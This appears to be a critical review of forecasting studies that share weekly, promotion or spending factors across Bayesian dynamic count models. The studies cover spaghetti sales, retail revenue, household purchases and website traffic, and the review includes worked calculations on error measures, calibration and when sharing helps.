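In two tests on supermarket spaghetti sales, forecasts that used a shared weekly factor were usually a few percent more accurate than forecasts from independent models. Berry and West compared the two types of model directly. Berry and colleagues also changed how the item model handles large purchases, so their gain could come from either change or both. The figures below are from the May and August 2018 preprints. Both papers appeared in journals in 2020, and the journal version by Berry and West adds comparisons with existing methods.

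### Four ways to score a forecast

An item model forecasts a whole probability distribution. The best single number to take from it depends on how the retailer counts errors. Suppose the forecast for tomorrow is:

| Packets sold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 15% | 25% | 25% | 15% | 10% | 5% | 5% |

The mean of this distribution, 2.35 packets, gives the lowest expected squared error, and the median, 2, gives the lowest expected absolute error. The (−1)-median gives the lowest expected percentage error. To find it, the forecaster leaves out zero, divides each remaining probability by its number of packets, and takes the median of the result, which here is 1. The (−1)-median is low because forecasting too high can produce larger percentage errors than forecasting too low. A forecast of 3 is wrong by 200% if one packet sells, but a forecast of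 1 is wrong by only 67% if three sell.

The two studies use four measures between them. In the table, $y$ is the day's sales, $f$ is the point forecast, $\bar y$ is the item's average daily sales so far and $P(j)$ is the forecast probability of selling $j$ packets or fewer. The last column gives each score if three packets sell tomorrow and the item has averaged two a day.

| Measure | Score for one forecast | Best point forecast | Example |
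|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled squared error | $(y-f)^2/\bar y^2$ | Mean | 0.11 |
| Absolute deviation | $\lvert y-f\rvert$ | Median | 1 |
| Absolute percentage error | $\lvert y-f\rvert / y$ | (−1)-median | 67% |
| Ranked probability score | $\sum_j [P(j)-1(y\le j)]^2$ | None: scores the whole distribution | 0.67 |

Both studies average each score over all test days, separately for each forecast horizon, and lower scores are better. For each measure, they use the point forecast that is optimal for it, so a model isn't penalized for using its mean where its median is the right forecast.

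In the ranked probability score, $1(y\le j)$ is 1 if actual sales were $j$ or fewer and 0 otherwise. The score adds up the squared gaps between the forecast's cumulative probabilities and these values. A forecast with all its probability on two packets would score 1, the same as its absolute error. The spread-out forecast above does better, at 0.67, because it put some probability on three. The ranked probability score is the only one of the four measures that improves when a forecast has the right width.

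Percentage error is undefined on a day with no sales, which makes it a poor measure for slow-selling items. Berry and West describe an extension that applies a separate penalty on those days, but they left percentage error out of their comparison.

None of the four measures matches a stocking decision exactly. If running out of an item costs nine times as much per packet as having one left over, the best stock level is the 90th percentile of the forecast, which is four packets in the example. Neither study scored such percentiles directly. West argues that forecasters should judge models by losses tied to specific decisions and treat statistical checks as a first step.

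### Seventeen items, four reported

Berry and West ran both kinds of model on 17 spaghetti items in one store for 200 days, starting in August 2009. They trained the models on the first 100 days, then forecast sales 1 to 14 days ahead on each of the next 100. Both kinds had the same price predictor and matched starting values, but they took the weekly pattern from different sources.

Of the 17 items, the preprint reports results for the four that Berry and West selected to represent high, moderate and low demand. The table gives the average reduction in error from sharing the weekly factor and, in brackets, the number of forecast horizons out of 14 at which the shared-factor model did better.

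| Item | Mean packets a day | Scaled squared error | Absolute deviation | Ranked probability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9.5 | 6% (14) | 2.8% (13) | 7% (14) |
| D | 3.2 | 6% (13) | 4% (13) | 7% (12) |
| E | 2.4 | 3% (12) | 1.2% (10) | 11% (14) |
| F | 0.1 | 4% (10) | 0% (0) | 3% (10) |

Their text gives conflicting accounts of item D's squared error at 14 days, and the table counts that horizon as no improvement.

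The difference for item F is zero because absolute deviation is calculated from the median forecast. Item F sells on about 9% of days, so in both models the chance of no sale is always above 50% and the median forecast is zero. The median would stay at zero even if a busy Saturday doubled the chance of a sale. The absolute deviation therefore equals the item's average sales under both models, as it would under a rule that always forecast zero. The other two measures differ between the models for item F because they use the mean or the full distribution.

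A 6% fall in squared error makes the typical error about 3% smaller. Retailers often set safety stock, the reserve they hold against forecast errors, in proportion to the typical error, so they could hold about 3% less for the same risk of running out. Berry and West say that even small gains on a number of items can have a profound effect on a retailer's costs, but they do not estimate the savings. Their claim is plausible for a chain with thousands of items in each store.

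The gains vary across forecast horizons without a clear pattern. Item C's squared error fell most, by 8% to 10%, in forecasts 10 to 14 days ahead. Item D's fell most, by 9% to 13%, at 2 to 9 days ahead, but by only 1% to 5% at 10 to 13 days. Item F gained most at 1, 7, 8 and 14 days, a pattern Berry and West describe as random. A better weekly pattern should help about equally at every horizon, because the test at each horizon covers all seven weekdays in nearly equal numbers. Most of this variation is therefore probably due to chance.

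### What size of gain is plausible?

A rough calculation, which does not come from either paper, suggests that single-digit gains are about as large as anyone should expect from replacing a blurred weekly pattern with a clear one.

Suppose an item's sales on a given weekday vary around a stable mean with variance $v$. A forecaster who knows that mean has an expected squared error of $v$, because the day's chance variation remains. A forecaster who estimates the mean by averaging $n$ earlier days of the same weekday has an expected squared error of

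$$v + \frac{v}{n} = v\left(1+\frac{1}{n}\right).$$

Estimating the mean therefore increases squared error by $1/n$. Berry and West's models had 14 weeks of data when forecasting began and 28 when it ended, so the increase falls from about 7% to about 4%. No method of estimating a stable weekly pattern could improve on a plain average by much more than that.

With sharing, the item model still has to estimate two quantities, the item's level and its loading, instead of the seven weekday quantities that an independent model estimates. Sharing can therefore remove five-sevenths of the inflation, or roughly 5% at the start of the test and 3% at the end. The reported reductions in squared error, between 3% and 6%, are close to this range.

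The inflation of $1/n$ does not depend on how much the item sells. A slow seller's weekly pattern is much harder to estimate, but its sales are also much noisier relative to their mean, and the two effects cancel in the ratio. This may be why items C and F show similar percentage gains even though their volumes differ almost a hundredfold.

Random variation in sales limits how accurate any forecast can be. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of Poisson-limited demand forecasts*, argue that forecasters should judge forecasts against the best accuracy possible in theory, and that in retail the Poisson distribution often sets this limit. Item E's daily sales have a mean of 2.4 and a variance of 5.5. If its sales were Poisson on each day, a forecaster who knew every day's mean exactly would still have an average squared error of 2.4, or 44% of the variance.

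Absolute deviation grows with the standard deviation of the errors, so its percentage gain should be about half the gain in squared error. Item C gained 2.8% in absolute deviation and 6% in squared error, and item E gained 1.2% and 3%. Item D's 4% gain in absolute deviation was somewhat more than half its 6% gain in squared error.

For bell-shaped errors, the ranked probability score also grows with the standard deviation, so its gain should again be about half that in squared error. Instead it was larger for three of the four items, and for item E it was 11% against 3%. A better estimate of the mean cannot explain a gap that large, so the two models' forecasts must also have differed in width or shape. For scale, a bell-shaped forecast with half the correct standard deviation scores about 8% worse than one with the correct width. Berry and West report that item E's score improved as the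 horizon lengthened, which is unusual, and suggest that its prediction intervals may have been better at longer range. They do not show how often each model's intervals contained the outcome in this comparison, so the source of the largest gain in the study remains unclear.

### Luck and the choice of random effect

A 5% gain for one item is hard to distinguish from chance with 100 days of forecasts. Under the simple assumptions above, the measured percentage reduction in squared error has a standard error of about $2/\sqrt{nT}$, where $T$ is the number of test days. With $n = 20$ weeks and $T = 100$, that is 4.5 percentage points, so a true gain of 5% could easily be measured as zero or 10%.

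Averaging over the 14 horizons does little to reduce this uncertainty, because the forecasts overlap. The 1,400 forecasts for each item cover little more than 100 days of sales. One unusual Saturday affects the results at almost every horizon, and forecasts of it made 13 and 14 days ahead use nearly the same weekly pattern. The 14 out of 14 for item C is therefore much weaker evidence than 14 independent successes would be.

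Averaging over items helps more. The four reductions in squared error average 4.75%, with a standard error of about 2.2 points if the items' errors are independent, so a real gain is likely but not certain. The true standard error would be larger if a storm or a holiday affected all four items. With all 17 items, it would be about 1.1 points under the same independence assumption. Berry and West had already run the models for the other 13, so they could have strengthened the evidence with little extra work by reporting those results.

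Neither supermarket preprint reports a formal test of the difference in forecast accuracy, such as the commonly used Diebold–Mariano test. This test averages the daily differences between two forecasts' losses and divides that average by a standard error that allows for dependence between days. *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* reviews how the test has been used and misused.

Berry and West also chose the discount factor $\rho$, which sets the size of the daily random effect, after seeing the results. They ran each model with $\rho$ at 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1, then reported only the lowest error for each item, measure and horizon. The chosen value could therefore differ between the 3-day and 4-day forecasts of the same item. A retailer has to fix $\rho$ in advance, so both models would do worse in use than in the test. Both were tested with the same four values, and nothing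 suggests that Berry and West meant to favour sharing. But each reported gain is the difference between the two models' lowest errors, which may come from different values of $\rho$, and this adds noise.

The choice of $\rho$ probably matters less for squared error, which depends only on the mean of the forecast. A lower $\rho$ raises that mean, because a random effect that averages zero on the log scale increases the average count. The increase is small when the linear predictor is well estimated. If its variance is 0.01 without the random effect, lowering $\rho$ from 1 to 0.4 raises the expected Poisson count by under 1%. A lower $\rho$ also slows the learning of the coefficients. The choice matters more for the ranked probability score, where the largest and least explained gains appear, because $\rho$ strongly affects the width of the forecast.

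### A missing comparison

Estimating a weekly pattern adds error to an independent model's forecasts, and for some items that error may outweigh the benefit of including the pattern. Neither study includes an item model without a weekly pattern, which would show how much of the gain came from the shared factor and how much from dropping six poorly estimated coefficients.

The table shows how much of each spaghetti item's variance the weekly pattern would account for if the items had the simulated PyBATS week used earlier, in which Saturday and Sunday are about a third above average. The last column shows the error added by estimating that pattern from 20 weeks of the item's own sales. This error is six-sevenths of $1/n$.

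| Item | Variance due to the weekly pattern | Cost of estimating it alone |
|---|---|---|
| C | 14% | 4% |
| D | 4% | 4% |
| E | 4% | 4% |
| F | 0.2% | 4% |

The independent pattern clearly improves the forecasts for item C. For items D and E, a model that treated every day alike would forecast about as well as the independent model, and for item F it would forecast better. The starting values somewhat limit the damage from the independent pattern, because they pull a slow item's seasonal coefficients towards zero in the yes/no part of its model.

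On these figures, much of item F's 4% gain could come from leaving out a weekly pattern that can't be estimated well from its sales. Items D and E would still gain from the store's pattern, because it provides the 4% benefit with a fraction of the estimation error. Sales in Berry and West's store may have varied more across the week than in the simulation, which would raise every figure in the middle column. They could have settled this with one more run of the item models.

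### Purchases and packets

Berry and colleagues tested forecasts for three spaghetti items on records of every purchase from June 2015 to July 2017. A dynamic count mixture model forecasts the number of purchases, and a second part, which they call a dynamic binary cascade, forecasts how many packets each customer buys.

The cascade is a series of yes/no questions. Given that a customer buys the item, the probability of taking more than one packet is $\pi_1$. Given more than one, the probability of taking more than two is $\pi_2$, and so on up to $\pi_4$. If $n_0$ is the day's number of purchases and $n_r$ is the number of purchases of more than $r$ packets, then

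$$n_r \mid n_{r-1} \sim \text{Binomial}(n_{r-1}, \pi_r), \qquad r = 1, 2, 3, 4.$$

The probability that a purchase exceeds $r$ packets is the product $\pi_1\pi_2\cdots\pi_r$. The following values are made up, but they give roughly the average purchase size in the data.

| Step | Probability of going on | Purchases that exceed this size | Expected number out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 1 packet | 0.30 | 30% | 6.0 |
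| More than 2 | 0.30 | 9% | 1.8 |
| More than 3 | 0.45 | 4.1% | 0.8 |
| More than 4 | 0.27 | 1.1% | 0.2 |

Purchases of five or more packets are rare, but each of the four probabilities used to model them is moderate. Each probability has its own dynamic regression, with a slowly drifting level and a constant promotion effect. A promotion can therefore make customers more likely to take a second packet without raising the chance of a very large order by the same proportion.

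Berry and colleagues stop the cascade at four packets because about 99% of purchases are of four or fewer. For larger purchases, they draw a size at random from the large purchases on record, so the model can never forecast a purchase bigger than the largest on record. A retailer can also leave the size unspecified and report only the probability of a larger purchase, but then the forecast has no definite mean.

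### Separating the two effects

The comparison involved three models. The benchmark was an independent dynamic count mixture model of daily packets sold. The independent cascade model forecast purchases and purchase sizes, and took its weekly pattern from the item's own purchases. The shared cascade model instead took its weekly pattern from all spaghetti purchases in the store. After a year of learning, each model forecast 1 to 14 days ahead on each of about 330 days.

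The preprint labels its items A, B and C, but the earlier study used the same labels for different records, so the preprint's items appear as X, Y and Z in the table. The reductions are for the shared cascade model relative to the benchmark.

| Item | Purchases a day | Packets a day | Absolute deviation | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 22.8 | 33 | 1.4% | 3.4% |
| Y | 19.8 | 28 | 2.6% | 4.3% |
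| Z | 4.7 | 7 | 1.6% | 1.6% |

Without the shared factor, the independent cascade model was about as accurate as the benchmark in absolute deviation for items X and Y, and less accurate at every horizon for item Z. The shared factor therefore accounts for essentially all the gain over the benchmark for X and Y, and for Z it more than made up for the cascade's lower accuracy.

Both cascade models had lower percentage errors than the benchmark at every horizon for items X and Y, so the cascade itself contributed to those gains. Berry and colleagues report the independent cascade model's errors only in a graph, so the gains can't be divided precisely between the cascade and the sharing. The results probably differ between the measures because the (−1)-median depends heavily on the probabilities of low sales, and the cascade changes the shape of the distribution as well as its centre. For item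 Z, the independent cascade model again did worse than the benchmark at 11 of the 14 horizons, while the shared version did better than the benchmark at 10.

Berry and colleagues tested a shared factor only with the cascade, which separates purchases from packets. Sharing might add less to a model of packets sold, because counts of packets are more erratic than counts of purchases. That should make both the total and the item's response to it harder to estimate.

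The gains in absolute deviation are smaller than most of those in the earlier study, as expected with a longer record. After a year, the plain $1/n$ calculation gives an inflation of only 2% in squared error, or 1% in absolute deviation. But the independent models could not make full use of the record, because they used a discount factor of 0.99 for the seasonal coefficients in the Poisson part. If the weekly pattern is constant, an average discounted at 0.99 is never more precise than a plain average of about 200 days, or 28 weeks. The inflation in squared error then stays at about 3.5%, and knowing the pattern perfectly would lower absolute deviation by a little under 2%, which is close to the reported gains of 1.4% to 2.6%.

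Part of the gain may also come from the shared weekly pattern's much longer memory. Its discount factor in the aggregate model was 0.999, while the independent models used 0.99. Halfway through the test, an independent model with a factor of 0.999 for its seasonal coefficients would have an inflation of only about 1.4%. By this calculation, changing that one setting would give a retailer more than half of the possible improvement without any sharing. Berry and colleagues took 0.99 from previous analyses of item sales and purchases, and it may suit items whose patterns drift. They did not report a comparison using equal discount factors. The mismatch matters much less in Berry and West's study, because the discount factor discards little from only 100 to 200 days of data.

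### How well the probabilities matched events

A forecast distribution can have an accurate mean and still give a retailer the wrong probability of running out of stock. Both preprints therefore check calibration, which is how closely forecast probabilities match how often events occur.

For the independent models in the first study, Berry and West grouped days by the forecast probability of at least one sale. The good agreement noted earlier for item A held in all ten groups, with probabilities from 30% to 80%. Item B's probabilities were all above 90% and showed no obvious fault.

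A second check finds the percentile of each day's sales within that day's forecast distribution. If the forecasts are right, these percentiles spread evenly between 0 and 100. Counts need an extra step, because a single count covers a range of percentiles. If the forecast gives a 40% chance of selling fewer than two packets and a 65% chance of selling two or fewer, a day with two sales gets a random percentile between 40 and 65. The percentiles were nearly even for item A, but for item B they came close to even only with the daily random effect, which agrees with the interval coverage of the two items.

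In *Dynamic Count Mixture Models (DCMM)*, their slides on the journal version, Tam, Chen and Zito describe the same calibration results and also conclude that sharing helped moderate sellers most.

In the second study, Berry and colleagues checked the shared cascade model's forecast intervals. Intervals meant to contain 65% of next-day outcomes contained about 60% for item X and 71% for item Z. For item Y, narrow intervals contained slightly too many outcomes, while those meant to contain 65% or 80% contained slightly too few. These errors are modest, even though the model had no daily random effect ($\rho = 1$). In the first study, the model needed a strong random effect to do as well on a fast-selling item. The cascade may explain the difference, because it accounts for bulk purchases that would otherwise look like unexplained variation. However, the studies also covered different items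 and years.

Two sample forecasts show how much results can vary between fortnights. A 50% interval should contain the outcome on about seven days in 14.

| Forecast made on | Item X | Item Y | Item Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 March 2017 | 7 of 14 | 11 of 14 | 8 of 14 |
| 25 April 2017 | 2 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 5 of 14 |

In the April fortnight, the point forecasts were somewhat too high for the three items. A general dip in the store's sales would have this effect. A shared weekly factor cannot predict such a dip because it describes only the differences between days of the week. The wider 90% intervals still covered actual sales on at least 13 of the 14 days for every item.

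Neither preprint compares the calibration of shared and independent versions of the same model. The ranked probability scores in the first study are the only evidence on whether sharing improved the full forecast distribution, and a better score could come from a better centre, a better width, or both.

### Seven items on one shelf

All seven items in the two comparisons are spaghetti, and each study covers one store. Both preprints recommend testing on many more items. Such tests are especially important because a retailer would apply the method automatically to thousands of products, and an average gain of 3% could hide losses on many of them.

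Holidays may also have affected the first study's results. Its forecasts ran from mid-November 2009 to mid-February 2010, a period that includes Thanksgiving, Christmas and New Year, but neither the item models nor the aggregate model had a term for holidays. Because Thanksgiving always falls on a Thursday, an independent model with a 100-day memory may have fitted one exceptional Thursday as a change in the weekly pattern and carried the error into December. The aggregate model, with a 1,000-day memory, would have changed less. Some of the measured advantage could therefore come from the aggregate model's lower sensitivity to holidays, and a retailer could also get that benefit by adding holiday terms to the independent models. The second study's forecasts covered most of a year, so holidays had less weight in its averages.

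## Which series gain from sharing, and which do not?

The earlier comparison of items A and B showed that a slow seller can borrow a less well-matched pattern than a fast seller can. A general condition, which is an illustration and does not come from any of the papers, shows how the limit depends on sales and on the length of the record. Let $d$ be the difference between the item's true Saturday effect and the aggregate's, on the log scale. If the forecaster copies the aggregate's effect, the expected squared error is $d^2$ plus the small variance $V_0$ of the aggregate estimate. If the forecaster instead uses $n$ Saturdays of the item's own sales, with a mean of $m$ packets, the variance is about $1/(nm)$, from the standard-error formula given earlier. Copying therefore wins on average when

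$$d^2 < \frac{1}{nm} - V_0 \approx \frac{1}{nm}.$$

Slow sales and short histories both make the right-hand side larger, so they allow more mismatch. The table covers the four items for which Berry and West reported results. It ignores $V_0$ and shows how far an item's Saturday multiplier can exceed the aggregate's before copying becomes the worse choice.

| Item | Mean packets a day | After 8 weeks | After 20 weeks | After 104 weeks |
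|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 9.5 | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| D | 3.2 | 22% | 13% | 6% |
| E | 2.4 | 26% | 16% | 7% |
| F | 0.1 | over 200% | about 100% | 36% |

The formula is rough for item F, which sells almost nothing in 8 weeks. Adding a loading relaxes the condition for every item, because $d$ then includes only differences in shape. But the item model also has to estimate the loading, which offsets part of the saving.

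The same reasoning gives the effect on forecasts. An error of $e$ in the log effect changes the forecast by about $me$ packets. Dividing its square by the Poisson variance $m$ gives a relative cost of $me^2$. The item's own estimate adds $1/n$ to squared error, as before, while copying adds $md^2$, so the relative gain from copying is

$$\frac{1}{n} - m d^2 .$$

The penalty for a mismatch grows with sales. After 20 weeks, with a mismatch of 0.10, item C would lose 4.5%, while items D, E and F would gain 1.8%, 2.6% and 4.9%.

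The pasta results do not follow that order, since item C's squared error fell at least as much as that of any slower-selling item. Item C's seasonal pattern may be close to the store's, especially because a best-seller makes up a large part of the total. Four items with such uncertain figures are too few to show whether sales volume matters in the way the formula predicts.

### Products with no history

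A new product is the extreme case, with $n = 0$. Yanchenko, Tierney and colleagues (2023), in *Reply to Discussions*, their response to published comments on their 2021 revenue paper, agree with one comment that sharing can make it possible to model products without past sales. This is a reasonable conjecture, but they do not test it there.

A shared weekly factor could help forecast how a new product's sales will vary across the week, but not their overall level. If a retailer's first guess at that level is wrong by a factor of two, the error is 0.69 on the log scale, more than twice a Saturday effect of 0.30.

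But the level soon becomes clearer. A product that sells three packets a day sells about 84 in four weeks, which reduces the standard error of its level to 0.11. Its Saturday effect, estimated from four Saturdays and about 12 packets, still has a standard error of 0.29. Sharing would therefore help most when the level is well estimated but the product's own weekly pattern is still too uncertain to make out. The retailer would also have to start the loading near one instead of zero.

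### Price discounts in 900 revenue series

The revenue study by Yanchenko and colleagues covers far more series than the spaghetti tests. It uses 104 weeks of weekly revenues for 100 product categories in each of nine groups of neighbouring stores in one US region. The researchers used the first year to choose the discount factors. In each week of the second year, they forecast revenue 12 weeks ahead, the horizon the retailer uses for pricing decisions.

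The shared quantity is the effect of price discounts and promotions. Three measures describe a category's promotions in a given week: the percentage of its items with a temporary price cut, the percentage on the front page of the advertising leaflet, and the percentage on special display at the back of the store. Items count for more if customers buy them often. The retailer sets promotions weeks in advance, so the forecaster can treat these measures as known.

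An aggregate model first estimates how a category's total revenue across the nine store groups responds to each measure. The model for one store group then uses the estimates in its own regression:

$$\log Y_t = \text{level}_t + \text{yearly effect}_t + \sum_{k=1}^{3}\beta_{k,t}\,m_{k,t}\,X_{k,t} + \nu_t .$$

Here $X_{k,t}$ is the store group's value of promotion measure $k$, $m_{k,t}$ is the aggregate model's estimate of its effect, and $\beta_{k,t}$ is the store group's loading. Suppose the aggregate effect of temporary price cuts is 0.4 and half the category is on offer. The expected rise in log revenue would be 0.20 for a store group with a loading of 1 and 0.30 for one with a loading of 1.5, which correspond to revenue increases of 22% and 35%.

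Unlike the weekly factor for spaghetti, this design does not reduce the number of coefficients. The independent model also has three promotion coefficients, each equivalent to a product $\beta_k m_k$. If the aggregate estimates never changed and the starting values carried little weight, the two models would give the same forecasts. Sharing can help only through the starting values and through changes over time in the estimated effects, so this is a weaker form of borrowing than sharing a ready-made weekly pattern.

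### Fewer than half improved at 12 weeks

Yanchenko and colleagues compared each model's average percentage error with the independent model's. They also tested adding net price, the average price customers paid after discounts. The table shows the percentage of the 900 pairs of category and store group that improved.

| Added to the independent model | 1 week ahead | 12 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
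| Shared promotion effects | 62% | 45% |
| Net price | 31% | 28% |
| Both | 52% | 37% |

At the 12-week horizon, the shared model improved 45% of the pairs. If sharing made no systematic difference, about half would improve by chance. With 900 independent comparisons, 45% would be clearly below half. But prices and promotions are very similar across the nine store groups, so the comparisons may provide only as much information as about 100 independent ones. The standard error would then be five percentage points, in which case the 12-week result is consistent with no overall effect and the 1-week result suggests a modest benefit.

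A count of pairs also does not measure the size of the changes. Large gains in 45% of pairs could outweigh small losses in the rest. The study describes some gains as large in revenue terms but does not report an average across all pairs.

The proposed remedy is to use the shared model for the pairs that gained and independent models for the others. This is sensible if the same pairs keep gaining, but the study identified them from the test year itself. Picking the better model afterwards would appear to help even if every difference were due to chance. A third year of data would show whether the same pairs still gain. Pairs that gained at 12 weeks also gained at 1 week, which is some sign of consistency.

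The 12-week results are weaker, possibly because customers' responses to promotions change. A 12-week forecast uses today's estimate of the promotion effect, which may be out of date by the time the promotion runs. A store's weekly pattern probably changes more slowly, which would make it safer to share in long-range forecasts.

### Sugar, soup and baked goods

Sugars and sweeteners gained from sharing in both large and small store groups. For about ten weeks of the test year, the estimated promotion effect was negative, which lowered the shared model's forecasts and brought them closer to actual revenue. A promotion can lower revenue even when it attracts buyers. For example, a 20% price cut that sells 10% more packets lowers revenue by 12%. The store groups responded similarly to promotions, so the aggregate estimate suited them all.

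For broth and dry soup, the benefit of sharing depended on the store group. Larger groups gained little, and the shared model forecast too low for them in weeks 20 to 30 of the test year. Forecasts for a smaller group did improve over the same weeks. The gain condition predicts this pattern, since a small group's own estimate is noisier, and replacing it with a shared estimate can help even when the shared estimate matches the group less well.

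Baked sweet goods did not gain from sharing. Until about week 35, the estimated promotion effect was close to zero and the two models made nearly identical forecasts. The effect then turned positive, and the shared model forecast too high until about week 50. Estimating a common effect more precisely does not improve forecasts when that effect predicts coming sales poorly.

Yanchenko and colleagues report that smaller store groups generally gained most, which they attribute to shared information having more influence on groups with less data. They support this with selected examples but do not break the 45% down by group size, so it is unclear how strong the tendency is.

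### More information, worse forecasts

With net price added to the shared model, the proportion of pairs that improved fell from 45% to 37%. Unlike planned promotions, net price depends on which discounts customers use, so a separate model has to forecast it 12 weeks ahead, and any error in that forecast passes into the revenue forecast. Net price also changes mainly because of promotions, which the model already includes, so it often adds error but little new information.

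Craft beer was an exception. Retailers rarely discount it, but its regular price drifts, and combining net price with shared promotion effects improved its forecasts. For rarely discounted categories such as alcohol, the study suggests sharing across related categories as well as store groups.

Holidays were another source of error. Two years of data contain too few Christmases to estimate a holiday effect, so the models left it out. When the researchers allowed for three holiday weeks, average percentage error fell by about 7% to 8%. A retailer with a longer record might gain more from adding holiday terms than from sharing promotion effects.

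To look for links between categories, the researchers also compared forecast errors in each of 40 categories with promotions in the others. They found that revenue from organic milk tended to exceed its forecast when more breakfast cereal was on promotion. Adding the cereal promotions to the milk model reduced the 12-week error in six of the nine store groups and left it almost unchanged in the other three. This is a useful lead, but some of the gain could reflect selection, because the researchers chose the pair from up to 1,600 combinations and measured the improvement on the same 52 weeks.

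### The shared effect as a single number

The revenue models use only the aggregate model's best estimate of each promotion effect and ignore its uncertainty. Yanchenko and colleagues accept that this makes the forecast ranges too narrow but judge the practical impact modest. In their later reply, they say it could be useful to evaluate the shortcut further.

As with a store's total sales, a shared error matters most when forecasts are added up. Suppose that uncertainty about the promotion effect adds an error of 5% to every store group's revenue, and each group has an independent error of 10%. The shortcut, which leaves out the shared error, would put the error at 10% instead of 11.2% for one group, but at 3.3% instead of 6.0% for the total of nine equal groups. A category manager planning for one store group could accept the shortcut more easily than an executive planning for the region.

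### Predictors that matter only at times

The baked-goods example suggests that the usefulness of a shared effect can change during the year. Korobilis and Montoya-Blandón (2023), in *Discussion of "Multivariate dynamic modeling for Bayesian forecasting of business revenue"*, propose handling such cases by letting a coefficient be exactly zero in some weeks and not in others, so that a predictor enters the forecast only when it is relevant. They point to a fast algorithm that can choose among hundreds of predictors in each period. An ordinary dynamic model can also let a coefficient drift towards zero, but only gradually, and an estimate near zero still adds noise to the forecast.

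They also suggest using data that arrive at other intervals, such as monthly household income, and adding expert opinion to the model every week. Because 12-week revenue is so hard to predict, they recommend also considering easier targets, such as whether revenue will rise or fall.

In their reply, Yanchenko and colleagues agree that extra predictors may help, and that some may be relevant only in certain periods. They describe two approaches from earlier work by West and coauthors. One is a "latent threshold" model, which sets a coefficient to zero while it is small. The other keeps a given set of predictors until forecasts deteriorate or a change seems likely to improve them. They also dispute the claim that, once their starting values are set, standard dynamic models learn only from data, since forecasters have long intervened in them when they had outside information. Neither the comment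 nor the reply tests dynamic selection on the revenue data, so it is unclear how many of the pairs that lost accuracy would regain it this way.

Two other commentators, So and Chen, proposed sharing only within blocks of similar stores or products, which Yanchenko and colleagues think could improve accuracy as well as speed. A retailer could define the blocks from geography and its product hierarchy. A smaller and more similar block reduces the mismatch $d$ in the gain condition, but it also contains fewer sales, so the variance $V_0$ of the shared estimate rises. Some blocks may stop being useful after an event such as the COVID-19 pandemic, which affected stores and categories differently. Yanchenko and colleagues warn in their reply that several ways of forming blocks may give about equally accurate forecasts, which would make it hard to choose between them from accuracy alone.

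### From a household's shopping trip to one item

Yanchenko, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting*, applied sharing to much sparser data, the weekly purchases of individual households. They formed three groups of 2,000 households, with high, moderate and low spending, from records of more than 500,000 households over 112 weeks. They focused on six items whose buyers often responded to discounts.

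Their method first forecasts whether a household will visit the store, then how much it will spend in total, in an item's category and in its sub-category, and finally how many units of the item it will buy. Each stage supplies a predictor for the next. The high-spending households visited the store in 96% of weeks, bought from the best-selling item's category in 72%, and bought from its sub-category in 59%. Purchases at these broader levels are more regular than purchases of one item, so they are easier to predict. The shared factor is the household's own spending, which links the items it buys.

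The table gives the median percentage error across households for the best-selling item, counting only weeks in which each household bought it. The models in the first column use sub-category spending from an earlier trip, and the others use spending in the same week.

| Households | Earlier spending | Same-week spending, forecast | Same-week spending, known |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-spending | 54% | 43% | 35% |
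| Moderate | 45% | 37% | 31% |
| Low-spending | 48% | 32% | 28% |

The last column uses this week's spending, which a retailer cannot know in advance, so it is not a true forecast. Knowing that a household spent money on soda this week helps considerably in predicting whether it bought a particular soda. When the models had to forecast the spending too, they kept a little over half of the improvement for the first two groups and about four-fifths for low-spending households. The remaining gain was still much larger than in the spaghetti tests.

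The other measures are harder to interpret. For low-spending households, the median absolute deviation was lower with forecast spending (0.45 units) than with known spending (0.77 units), even though known spending provides more information. This is probably because the two versions covered different weeks. With known spending, the item model applies only to weeks when the household bought from the sub-category. The version with forecast spending also covers weeks without such a purchase, when a forecast of zero is often exactly right.

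The models were weak at forecasting the visit itself. For high-spending households, their point forecasts were wrong in 16% of household-weeks, while always predicting a visit would have been wrong in only 4%. These errors affect every later stage. Depending on which point forecast the researchers passed down, the models either predicted too many purchases from the sub-category or missed too many.

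The study also compared the staged method with models that forecast the item directly, and both used only earlier spending as input. For low-spending households, a percentage error adjusted for weeks without sales fell with the staged method from 0.60 to 0.50 for one item, from 0.62 to 0.37 for another and from 0.87 to 0.52 for a third. However, the staged item models took as given whether the household had bought from the sub-category that week, so their task seems to have been easier.

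### Sharing across households

In the comparisons so far, each household's forecast used only its own spending. Yanchenko and colleagues also tested sharing between households by replacing each household's discount on the item with the average discount across its group. The median absolute deviation fell by about 8% for high-spending households, 7% for moderate ones and 5% for low-spending ones. Forecasts improved for most households, although these models again treated same-week spending as known.

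The gain condition implies the opposite order, because low-spending households provide the least data. But this test changed the predictor and did not pool the households' responses to discounts. Each household still had its own coefficient. The records show a household's discount only when it bought the item, so the researchers had to fill in a value for every other week. An average over 2,000 households is probably a better measure of the offer than one household's partly imputed record. Some of the improvement may therefore come from cleaner data, which would help frequent buyers as well as occasional ones.

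### Surges in web traffic

Lavine and colleagues tested shared factors outside retail, on visitors moving between sections of the Fox News website. They forecast how many visitors moved to the News section from each of 11 other sections, such as Sports and Travel, in five-minute intervals over one day in September 2015. Each of these flows averaged more than one visitor per interval.

The item model for a flow is a Poisson regression with a drifting level and two factors, which are the logarithms of the total flow out of the section visitors are leaving and the total flow into News. Separate aggregate models forecast these totals from a level and a trend. The factors therefore follow surges and lulls in traffic as they happen, unlike a weekly factor, which describes a repeating pattern.

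The comparison scored each model by the probability its one-step-ahead forecasts gave to the observed counts. The evidence for the shared-factor model grew steadily through the day. Its forecasts of cumulative flows over short periods were also better calibrated than those of independent models.

This result supports the shared-factor model as a whole but does not show that it forecast any single flow more accurately. The new model added the factors and also used a copula to forecast the 11 flows jointly. A joint model can score much better just because it accounts for correlation between the flows' errors. If the errors were normally distributed and every pair of flows had a correlation of only 0.1, a model that allowed for this correlation would gain about 0.18 per step in log probability over one that did not, or about 51 over 284 steps, even if their forecasts for each flow were identical.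 The study reports no accuracy figures by flow that would separate the effect of the factors from that of the copula.

The joint improvement may matter most for monitoring a website, where an operator wants to know whether an unusual combination of flows signals a fault. A retailer ordering one item needs a better forecast for that item, and the network study offers little evidence on whether sharing provides one.

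### Tests by other researchers

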